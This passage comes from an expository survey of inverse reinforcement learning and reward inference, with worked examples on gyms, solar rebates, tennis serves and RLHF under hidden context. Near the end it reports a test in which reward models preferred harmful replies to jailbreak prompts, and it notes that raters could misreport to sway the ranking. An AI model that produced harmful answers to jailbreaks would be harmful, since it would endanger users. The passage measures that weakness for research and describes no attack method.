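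The estimates are good partly because the simulated data include the profits of firms that stay in the market, which show fairly directly how much the firms differ. By contrast, a gym has no record of how much each member enjoyed her visits. When all the firms were identical, maximum likelihood with full solutions did better than the new algorithm.

Ching and colleagues ran a test closer to the gym, with only choices and prices in the records. Each week, say, a shopper visits one of two supermarket chains or neither. Each visit earns a stamp, and she gets a gift after two stamps at one chain or four at the other. Most visits bring only a stamp, so she has to plan. If her discount factor is 0.8 and the four-stamp gift is worth 5 to her, it adds at most 5 × 0.8³ ≈ 2.6 to the value of the first of the four visits. The state is the number of stamps on each card, so there are eight states. The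 value of the four-stamp gift varies across shoppers, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which the algorithm estimated as 4.95 and 1.03.

The table shows the seconds per round for 1,000 shoppers with 100 periods each.

| Discount factor | Identical shoppers, full solution | Identical shoppers, new algorithm | Different shoppers, full solution | Different shoppers, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
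| 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 31.5 | 19.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 65.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 613 | 18.4 |

For identical, impatient shoppers, solving the equation takes less time than averaging 1,000 stored values. But a full solution needs more rounds as the discount factor rises, while the new algorithm always needs only one. With different shoppers and a discount factor of 0.98, 10,000 rounds would take about 70 days with full solutions and about two days with the new algorithm.

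The saving in computation is largest where the choices provide the least information about the rewards. Ching and colleagues report less precise estimates at a discount factor of 0.98, especially for the values of the gifts and the chains. A very patient shopper cares almost as much about the first stamp as about the last. A better gift therefore raises her visits by about the same amount at every stage of the card, just as a general liking for the chain would, and faster computation doesn't help to separate the two effects.

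### Drawing the hidden tastes as well

In 2009, Andriy Norets extended the algorithm to persistent tastes. His approach uses *data augmentation*, which treats a person's taste in each month as one more unknown to draw, instead of averaging over every path her taste could have taken.

The sampler first draws a path of tastes that fits the person's choices and the current parameters. It then draws new parameters as if that path had been observed. For example, it can estimate how much of a taste carries over by comparing each month's taste with the previous month's. Because the path is redrawn each round, the posterior reflects the observer's uncertainty about it.

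For 1,000 gym members observed for twelve months, this adds 12,000 unknowns, which are strongly correlated between neighbouring months. Suppose 95% of a taste carries over each month. If the sampler redraws one month's taste while holding the months on either side fixed, the new value's standard deviation is only about 23% of the standard deviation of tastes in the population. The sampler can then take many rounds to change a member's tastes from keen to lukewarm across the whole year.

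Norets also changed how the algorithm reuses earlier results. Ching and colleagues explain that he takes the values from the nearest stored guesses instead of weighting all of them by a bell curve. They considered it an open question which method works better.

The mixture of Gumbel distributions in Norets's later work with Shimizu also keeps the planning manageable. If all options share a component's scale, the log-sum formula still applies within that component, so the observer can calculate it once per component and average the results. More components can match more shapes, but each one adds parameters that the observer has to estimate from the choices.

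### Guessing the values instead of the reward

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler for IRL also needs a new Q for every guess at the reward. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called ValueWalk, which guesses Q and works out the reward from it. Going from a reward to Q takes many rounds of the Bellman equation, but going back takes one subtraction:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

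For the investor, the Q-values of going and skipping are 35 and 32 when she is fit, and 30 and 27 when she isn't. Going leads to being fit and skipping leads to being unfit, so the observer subtracts 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 from the values of going and 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the values of skipping. The rewards for going and skipping are then 3.5 and 5 when she is fit, and −1.5 and 0 when she isn't, so being fit is worth 5 and going is worth −1.5.

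ValueWalk calculates the likelihood from Q and the prior from the reward. Equal steps in Q don't always correspond to equal steps in the reward, so the program multiplies the prior by a correction factor that depends on the best policy. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the factor made no significant difference in practice. That makes sense if the demonstrations leave little doubt about the best policy, because the factor is then the same for nearly every plausible Q, but it could matter more with short records. In the gym example, the factor is 0.1 if the best policy is always to go and 0.01 if it is to go only when fit. Leaving it out would give the second policy ten times too much weight relative to the first.

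Because the calculation is short, the program can also compute the posterior's slope with respect to Q. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, uses this slope to propose guesses that are far from the current one but still have a good chance of being accepted. Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's sampler in problems with a finite number of states.

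In tests with continuous states, ValueWalk captured the posterior over rewards better than AVRIL, a 2021 method based on *variational inference*, and was better at imitating the expert. Variational methods choose a family of simple distributions in advance and search for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually fast, but the result can only take shapes that the family includes.

The shape of the approximation matters a great deal when choices leave the reward ambiguous. In the earlier example where the gym records revealed only that b + 0.9a = 3, the posterior standard deviation of b, the reward for going, was 0.67. It is still 0.67 if the records show this sum only to within about 0.1. Many variational methods assume that the unknowns are independent. The best-fitting approximation with this assumption gives b a standard deviation of only 0.10, because it ignores that a higher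 a could make up for a lower b. An observer who used it would be far too sure that the member enjoys going. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper, applies variational inference to the Q-values, so the choice of family matters there too.

ValueWalk's subtraction also requires the reward to have as many free parameters as Q. Rust's linear model has 180 Q-values, one for each combination of mileage and action, but only two unknowns, θ and RC. Almost any guess at the Q-values would imply costs that no θ and RC could produce. The method suits flexible rewards better than the rewards with few parameters that economists usually estimate.

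When the observer has no model of the transitions, Bajgar and colleagues suggest using the single recorded next state as a crude approximation to the expectation over next states. The recorded outcome differs from that expectation by chance, so the reward at which the prior is evaluated contains random error.

### Solar panels in Austin

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian sampling to study a real policy problem. The data cover individual households in and around Austin, Texas, and include the property's characteristics, its electricity use and when, if ever, the household installed solar panels. Each quarter, a household without panels either installs them or waits. The reward for installing depends on the financial return, which includes any rebate, and on how many neighbours already have panels. Households also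 differ in ways the records don't show, such as attitudes to renewable energy.

A household that considers waiting has to predict future costs and rebates, and how many neighbours will install panels in the meantime. Because those neighbours are making the same calculation, Souyris and colleagues run their policy simulations by looking for an equilibrium in which the households' choices and the spread of panels are consistent with each other.

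Souyris and colleagues estimate that neighbours within a mile have the most influence and that wealthier households tend to install earlier. Their model predicted installations in held-out data better than two standard models and a version with short-sighted households. They also used prediction error on held-out data to choose among versions of their model. If they used the same held-out data for both, the comparison somewhat favours the version they chose.

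In their simulations, a rebate of limited duration did better than a long and costly programme, partly because households hurried to install before it ended. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that installing is worth −3 without a rebate and −1 with one, waiting is worth 0 this quarter, the quarterly discount factor is 0.98, and the shocks, which stand for reasons such as a roof that needs replacing anyway, have unit scale. Without a rebate, 1.9% of the remaining households install each quarter. A permanent rebate raises this to 4.2%. With a one-year rebate, the rate is 9.7% in the first quarter and 12.5% in the last, and 37% of households install within the year. The permanent rebate would take almost three years to reach that share. Short-sighted households would respond identically to both rebates, so a model that ignored foresight would not predict any advantage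 from an end date.

Souyris and colleagues also found that lowering the rebate in two steps worked better than many small reductions. Varying the rebate by area helped, while varying it by home value made little difference. These results depend on the estimated influence of neighbours, which is hard to separate from shared tastes. People who care about renewable energy may choose to live near one another, so their panels would cluster even if nobody copied anyone. Allowing for hidden differences between households solves this only if the model allows those differences to cluster too. Each household installs panels at most once, so its record is weak evidence of its tastes, and estimates for individual households must rely heavily on the assumed population distribution.

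### Large problems and hidden errors

The algorithm of Imai and colleagues needs a stored value for every state. For 1,000 people with 1,000 stored guesses each, eight states require 8 million numbers, which fit easily in memory. Ten thousand states would require 10 billion numbers, or about 80 gigabytes. Ching and colleagues suggest storing only one person's values in each round and using them for everyone, which cuts the memory by a factor of 1,000. This works because two people with the same parameters also have the same V. With continuous states, the sampler can update one randomly chosen state per round, but it then needs stored values from nearby states and parameters.

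The shortcut also saves less when the problem has a known end date, such as retirement in a model of careers. The observer can then solve the equation in one pass, working backwards from the last period, so a high discount factor doesn't add rounds.

A sampler can also move too slowly, especially when individual records are short. Suppose each person's record measures her taste with an error variance nine times the variance of tastes in the population. If the sampler alternates between individual tastes and the population mean, successive draws of the mean have a correlation of 0.9. Ten thousand draws then estimate the mean only about as precisely as 530 independent ones. The observer can detect the slow movement by plotting the draws, unless the posterior has a second peak that the sampler never reached.

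Errors in the stored values are harder to notice. Suppose the posterior standard deviation of each parameter is 0.02 and h is 0.01. With one parameter, about 380 of 1,000 stored guesses lie within h of the centre of the posterior. With six independent parameters, only about three are that close in all six. Further from the centre, there may be no guesses that close. The formula still returns a number, based mostly on the nearest guess, and nothing in the output shows that the estimate is poor. Imai and colleagues recommend changing only four or five parameters at a time in larger models.

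Ching and colleagues suggest solving the model exactly every 1,000 rounds or so, at the average of the recent draws, and storing more guesses if the approximate values are too far off. This check takes little computation and is worth doing. But the average lies where the most guesses are stored, so the check is least likely to find errors in the outer parts of the posterior, which determine the width of the intervals.

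The test with simulated firms suggests that such errors can occur. If a sampler works well, the posterior standard deviation should roughly match how much the estimates vary between simulated data sets. For the firms' mean profitability, both were 0.0104. For the cost of entering the market, the posterior standard deviation averaged 0.016, but the estimates varied by 0.022. Imai and colleagues describe the two measures as very close, which is true for most of the parameters. For the entry cost, however, a 95% interval would contain the true value only about 84% of the time. An analyst with one real data set would not see this mismatch, because they would have only the posterior standard deviation. Either poor approximations or slow movement of the sampler could be responsible.

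## When people misjudge the future or plan badly

To explain a person's choice by her reward, the observer also needs an account of how she gets from what she wants to what she does. The methods so far have mostly assumed that she solves a Bellman equation using the true probabilities. Using the true probabilities is known as rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call a strong identifying assumption. Without it, the observer has far more unknowns than data. Harold Zurcher's choices provide 90 probabilities, one for each mileage bin, but describing his beliefs about next month's mileage could take 90 × 89 × 2 = 16,020 numbers.

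The worker can again train for a reward of −1 now or rest for a reward of 0, but this time the later payoff from training is uncertain. If she passes the course, she gets a qualification next period worth W to her. She believes she will pass with probability p, so the advantage of enrolling is −1 + βpW. As before, 69% of such workers enrol, so the advantage is 0.8 and βpW must be 1.8. We can infer only this product of patience (β), belief (p) and taste (W) from their choices. Here are three of the many workers who would fit these choices, when the true pass rate is 80%.

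| Worker | β | Believed pass rate | W | Enrols now | Enrols after learning the true pass rate | Enrols if the qualification comes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.9 | 80% | 2.5 | 69% | 69% | 73% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 40% | 5 | 69% | 93% | 73% |
| Impatient | 0.45 | 80% | 5 | 69% | 69% | 95% |

An observer who assumes rational expectations and a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that all three value the qualification at 2.5. He will therefore expect a leaflet about the pass rate to have no effect on the pessimist, but it would actually raise her enrolment to 93%.

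As with GLADIUS, leaving out the transition probabilities doesn't avoid the assumption. If 80% of the workers who enrolled went on to pass, the estimate of W reflects that pass rate because it uses the recorded outcomes, even if the workers expected a different rate.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn if he assumed nothing about how people plan. They define a *planner* p as a function that turns a reward R into a policy p(R). The planner includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π for every situation and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

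Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. The gym member might hate both exercise and fitness and be very bad at avoiding them. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because π already includes what she would do in all of them. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one caused by reward shaping, which choices in a second environment can often reduce.

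Acting on such ignorance can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows on her behalf, there is a reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible. For example, in a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. A machine that tosses a coin can lose 1 on average, and any other rule can lose more if she prefers the action it chooses less often.

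A planner that fails in exactly the right way sounds complicated, so the observer might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π for every reward.
- She gets 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she considers only the present moment.
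- She gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding a few lines to the shortest program for the true pair, to apply the planner to the reward, gives a program for π. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the absurd pairs. The shortest program for an absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the true pair, and it may be much shorter. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program. If the true pair's program is 20 bits longer than an absurd pair's, the true pair starts out about a million times less probable, and the data can't reverse this because both pairs fit it perfectly.

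The same method produces a mirror image of the true pair. In the true pair, the investor values being fit at 5 and going at −1.5, and she picks the best policy. In the mirror image, she values being fit at −5 and going at 1.5, and she picks the worst policy. The mirror image takes only two extra minus signs to describe, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either pair.

The claim that the true pair is much longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a realistic planner needs an enormous amount of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds.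 This makes the conjecture plausible, but nobody has measured the length of a realistic pair. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image is still a problem, so choosing the simplest pair wouldn't determine what the person wants.

Records of more people don't solve the problem either, because the observer can treat a whole population's policies as one long policy and build the same absurd pairs from it.

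### What the observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, or assumptions about rewards or planners that he can't deduce from behaviour. People often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a weak one, such as that people rarely choose the worst available option, can help by ruling out the investor's mirror image. The softmax model is a much stronger normative assumption, because it treats every departure from the best action as random.

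Evidence other than choices can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has them. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. If she were human, the observer would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

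An easier method is to ask the three workers what pass rate they expect, since the pessimist's answer will distinguish her from the other two. The observer has to assume that she answers honestly and understands percentages, but this is usually more believable than assuming that her expectations are correct.

The researcher may also know something about the planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make the model of human behaviour more realistic: adding particular biases by hand and learning the planner from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner, either by starting from a nearly rational one and adjusting it to fit behaviour, or by training it on tasks with known rewards.

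### When the reward is known

In professional tennis, the reward is arguably known, since a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The choice of serve can then reveal what the server believes. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) uses Match Charting Project data on whether professionals served to the receiver's left, right or body.

A tennis server has to vary his direction so that the receiver can't anticipate it. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, every serve strategy he might use gives him the same chance of winning the game, because he would use a better one more often. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They then used dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation, to find each server's best strategy. For most of the elite servers, that strategy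 gave a significantly higher chance of winning than the one they actually used.

Choices can reveal beliefs. Suppose a tennis server aims left 73% of the time and right 27%, and his taste shocks have a scale of 2 percentage points of winning probability. The softmax implies that he thinks serving left raises his chance of winning by 2 × log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 2 points. If serving right wins more often, his belief is wrong. Rawat and Rust note that the tennis study also had to restrict the form of beliefs.

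Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs, which assumes that the servers care only about winning the game. A server who is protecting a sore shoulder, or saving a surprise serve for a later game, would also depart from the best strategy. Because the reward is fixed at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the model would treat his caution as a distorted belief.

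### Inferring biases and preferences together

The observer usually knows neither the reward nor the beliefs. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman model people who may have false beliefs and discount the future inconsistently. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer from people's choices what they want.

The inconsistency comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, where a reward t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 1 and each period is a minute. A woman on her way to lunch will pass a donut shop in three minutes and reach a salad bar in four. A donut is worth 6 to her and a salad 10. When she sets out, the donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the salad 10/5 = 2, so she plans to have the salad. At the shop, the donut is worth 6 and the salad 10/2 = 5, so she buys the donut. With a constant discount factor, both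 values would have grown in the same proportion and she would have kept to her plan.

A *naive* hyperbolic discounter doesn't foresee this change of mind, but a *sophisticated* one does and may avoid the shop by taking a route that reaches the salad bar in five minutes. On that route, the salad is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 when she sets out, still more than the donut. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor would probably conclude that the naive woman prefers donuts and that the sophisticated one enjoys the longer walk. A model that includes both kinds of planner can explain both women's behaviour with the same tastes.

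Weak hyperbolic discounting may have no visible effect on people's choices. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), simulated people with a hyperbolic discount rate k of at least 2 followed a time-inconsistent path. Those with k of 0.5 or less took the same path as someone with a constant discount factor of 0.95, so an observer could not tell from that path which kind of discounting they used.

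People may also still be learning what their actions lead to. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that such learning can make their choices more informative. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she prefers. But a learner who presses one button, gets an apple and presses it again gives evidence that she likes apples.

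Watching someone learn can even distinguish rewards that lead to the same final policy. Giles and Chan created four such rewards by reward shaping. After 500 demonstrations by a fairly consistent learner, the observer was almost certain which reward was true. Demonstrations by someone who already knew the task left all four equally probable. The learner reacted differently to the four rewards while she was still learning. The observer could use these reactions because he knew exactly how she learned, which he wouldn't know about a real person.

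Giles and Chan next tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether a traveller already knows the grid or is still learning it. A simulated traveller crossed a 5 × 5 grid with two reward squares, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. This gave 25 possible pairs of values, each with a prior probability of 4%. The observer watched 181 journeys, and the experiment was repeated 150 times. When the observer made either mistake, the average posterior probability of the true pair barely rose above 4%.

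Smaller errors about how a person learned did less harm. The learners differed in λ, a number between 0 and 1 that set how much they relied on the rewards that followed an action rather than on their current estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, the posterior probability of the true reward was at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. Treating a learner as an expert did the most harm in early journeys, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations. All the learners were simulated and followed simple rules.

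*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) studies people who plan in large steps. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. An observer who assumes the traveler considered every option may conclude that the traveler likes sitting in taxis.

In their model, she chooses among *options*, which are single actions or familiar routines such as "drive to work", according to a softmax. The observer sees only the individual actions, so he adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences o that could have produced the record:

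$$P(\text{actions}\mid\theta)=\sum_{o}P(\text{actions}\mid o)\,P(o\mid\theta)$$

Suppose a taxi driver takes a passenger somewhere by first driving to his own workplace, which is next door to the destination. The usual model can explain the detour only as a mistake or a liking for the streets on the way, but the hierarchical model can also explain it as a familiar routine. Cundy and Filan tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where up to five squares were free to enter, which gave about 6.7 million possible rewards. Given only a few journeys by a driver who used routines, the hierarchical model was accurate, while standard Bayesian IRL failed.

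They also used records from Wikispeedia, a game where people follow links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. Including routines made predictions of the players' goals much more accurate. This is useful evidence because the players are real and the game sets their goals, so the researchers could check the predictions. But a player's goal is a single article, which is much simpler than a full set of preferences. The method's computation also grows quickly. If routines can lead to m landmarks, each from n other states, up to n^m option sequences may fit a record, which is 100,000 for ten states and five landmarks.

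### How far a wrong model can mislead

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can change the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that a tiny bias in behaviour can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They found support for this in control tasks with simulated and human data.

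The softmax for a single choice shows how both can be true. If someone picks an option 99% of the time, the inferred advantage is log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. At 99.99%, it is 9.2. A change of less than one percentage point doubles the estimate, which grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. If all choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a one-point change moves the advantage by at most about 0.12. An observer should therefore be most careful with rewards inferred from things people almost always or almost never do.

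Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen limit, and conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. This is compatible with Hong and Bhatia's proportional bound because that bound requires extra assumptions. Whether those assumptions hold for a particular data set matters more than the general results.

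Simulations suggest that using the wrong model of how a person plans can hurt reward inference more than the person's irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational planner in randomly generated problems and a driving task. When the observer knew which kind of planner the person was, irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer. Treating everyone as noisily rational reduced accuracy by much more than the differences between the planners did. In one example, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she didn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumed she was noisily rational concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the larger one.

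### Imperfect people who also differ

If an observer is wrong about what people believe, differences in their beliefs can look like differences in taste. Suppose all workers value the qualification at 5 and have a discount factor of 0.9, but a third of them expect a pass rate of 20%, a third 40% and a third 80%. They enrol 48%, 69% and 93% of the time. An observer who assumes that everyone expects 80% will infer values of 1.25, 2.5 and 5. With long enough records, a mixture model would find three types of worker who seem to value the qualification differently, and the choices would give no evidence against this. Telling everyone the true pass rate of 80% would bring enrolment to 93% in all three groups.

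Differences in patience can also look like a bias. Suppose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a group. The average weight on a reward t periods away is then 1/(t + 1), the same hyperbolic weight as in the lunch example. On average, the group would value the salad more when setting out and the donut more at the shop, even though nobody's own preference reverses. The observer can avoid mistaking this for a bias by following individuals instead of averages.

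People sometimes seem irrational because the data on their choices leave out something they knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical doctors who always give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the data don't record blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would infer that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. A machine that maximised the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

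Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. Their method first fits one reward to all the records. It then holds that reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments for each patient that explain the choices the shared reward doesn't. They report that the size of the adjustments was proportional to the amount of missing information in their experiments, which included simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and intensive-care records. The method doesn't recover the missing information itself. It also assumes that the doctors are experts, so if some were careless, their errors would be counted as missing information.

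Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead assume that the observer sets a limit in advance on how far each person's behaviour might fall short of the best. The observer then keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Suppose three treatments, A, B and C, have rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1. If one doctor always chooses A and falls short by at most 0.1, the reward for C can be no higher than 0.55. If a second doctor always chooses B and falls short by at most 0.2, the highest possible reward for C drops to 0.43.

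Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of possible rewards. If people's behavior varies enough, this set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal. They also construct cases where maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking people have a large error that their own method avoids. However, a reward that is the same for everything always satisfies the constraints that define the set, so the observer needs another rule for choosing a useful reward.

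The stated limits also have to be correct, and everyone has to share the same true reward. Suppose the first doctor's rewards for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, perhaps because they weigh side effects differently. Each doctor then makes the best choice under her own rewards, but that choice falls 0.7 short of the best under the other's. The limits of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore rule out both doctors' true rewards, yet they allow rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which belong to neither doctor.

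## What is lost when many people are treated as one

A single reward can predict average behavior well even if it describes no individual. In the gym where half of the members go in 90% of months and half in 10%, a model with one shared reward treats everyone as indifferent between going and skipping. It correctly forecasts total attendance, 50%, as long as nothing changes. It fails when the gym changes its terms or when somebody uses the reward to make decisions for individual members.

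### One gym, two forecasts

Suppose the gym offers a bonus worth 1 for each visit. If everyone shares one reward, the advantage of going rises from 0 to 1, and attendance rises from 50% to 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 73%. In fact, going is worth about 2.2 to the regulars and −2.2 to the occasional visitors, so true attendance is

$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.2}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{1.2}}\right]\approx\tfrac12\,(0.96+0.23)\approx 0.60$$

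Most regulars were going anyway, and most occasional visitors dislike going so much that the bonus doesn't bring them in. Reaching 73% would take a bonus of about 2.1.

The softmax shows why the pooled forecast is too high. If a person goes with probability p, a small bonus b raises that probability by about b × p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The average of this response over the population is

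$$\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}=\bar p\,(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p_i)=0.25-0.16=0.09$$

The pooled model leaves out the variance, so it overstates the effect of a small bonus by a factor of 2.8. If members have no habits and their tastes don't change, the left-hand side also equals the share of members who go in one month and skip the next. An observer with two months of records per person can therefore estimate the response to a small bonus without knowing how many types there are.

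For the same reason, a population model with the wrong shape can still give nearly correct predictions for small changes. The table includes the normal population with a standard deviation of 4.1, which fits three months of this gym's records.

| Bonus | One shared reward | Normal population | Two types (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 84% |

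Suppose an app books visits for members. A pooled reward of 0 gives it no basis for choosing whether to book. If it books for everyone, the occasional visitors each lose 2.2 a month, and if it books for nobody, the regulars each miss out on 2.2. Deciding by coin toss every month suits neither group. Booking only for the regulars would gain an average of 1.1 a month per member.

### How comparisons turn into votes

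Developers of chatbots meet the same problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a score u, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is a softmax with two options:

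$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

The score u has no subscript for the rater, so this is again the single-utility model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how she interpreted the instructions. They prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank replies by the average probability that each wins against the alternatives, called its *Borda count* after a voting rule. This is because fitting adjusts each score until the reply's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A reply with a higher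 score has a higher predicted chance of beating every other reply, so it must also have won more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20. Showing it raises average utility by 3.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. If the low-income students gained only 2, showing it would lower average utility by 0.4, yet the comparisons would be identical if each student picks what she prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility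 from such comparisons alone.

The Borda count also depends on which replies the raters see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, too, ranks replies by Borda count, and gives an example with two equally common types of user. The last column below assumes that all three replies are equally common among the alternatives.

| Reply | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward | Chance of beating a random alternative |
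|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 46.8% |

Reply 2 has the highest average reward, but reply 1 has the highest Borda count. If reply 3 makes up only 2% of the alternatives and the other two are equally common, reply 2 comes first, but at 4%, reply 1 does. People's tastes are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't reverse the result.

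To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These were ordinary survey questions, not comparisons of chatbot replies, so the figures show only that real disagreements can make such reversals possible.

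Raters can also exploit the rule. In the example with three replies, honest raters of type B choose reply 1 over reply 3 about 27% of the time. If type B raters instead did so only 15% of the time, reply 2, their favourite, would overtake reply 1.

But hidden context is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks replies the same way as average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise to each reply's utility, and the noise has the same well-behaved distribution for every reply. The Borda count also tends to give less weight to extreme tastes. This hurts the low-income students, but it can protect everyone else from a small group with extreme and harmful demands.

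### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of utilities for each reply. In one version of this *distributional preference learning*, each reply has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks a reply whose comparisons depend heavily on something the model doesn't see.

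One test of the idea used a data set in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model was not given the standard each rater had used. Differences between replies accounted for 53% of the variation in utility in the combined data, compared with 89% in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data. The method had therefore detected the mix of standards in the combined data.

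The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of them. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13% in the better of the two distributional models, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this scoring, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard one, at 31% and 32%, so the gain came from penalising disputed replies. The same scoring would count against the Pell Grant information, because it ignores the students who gain 20.

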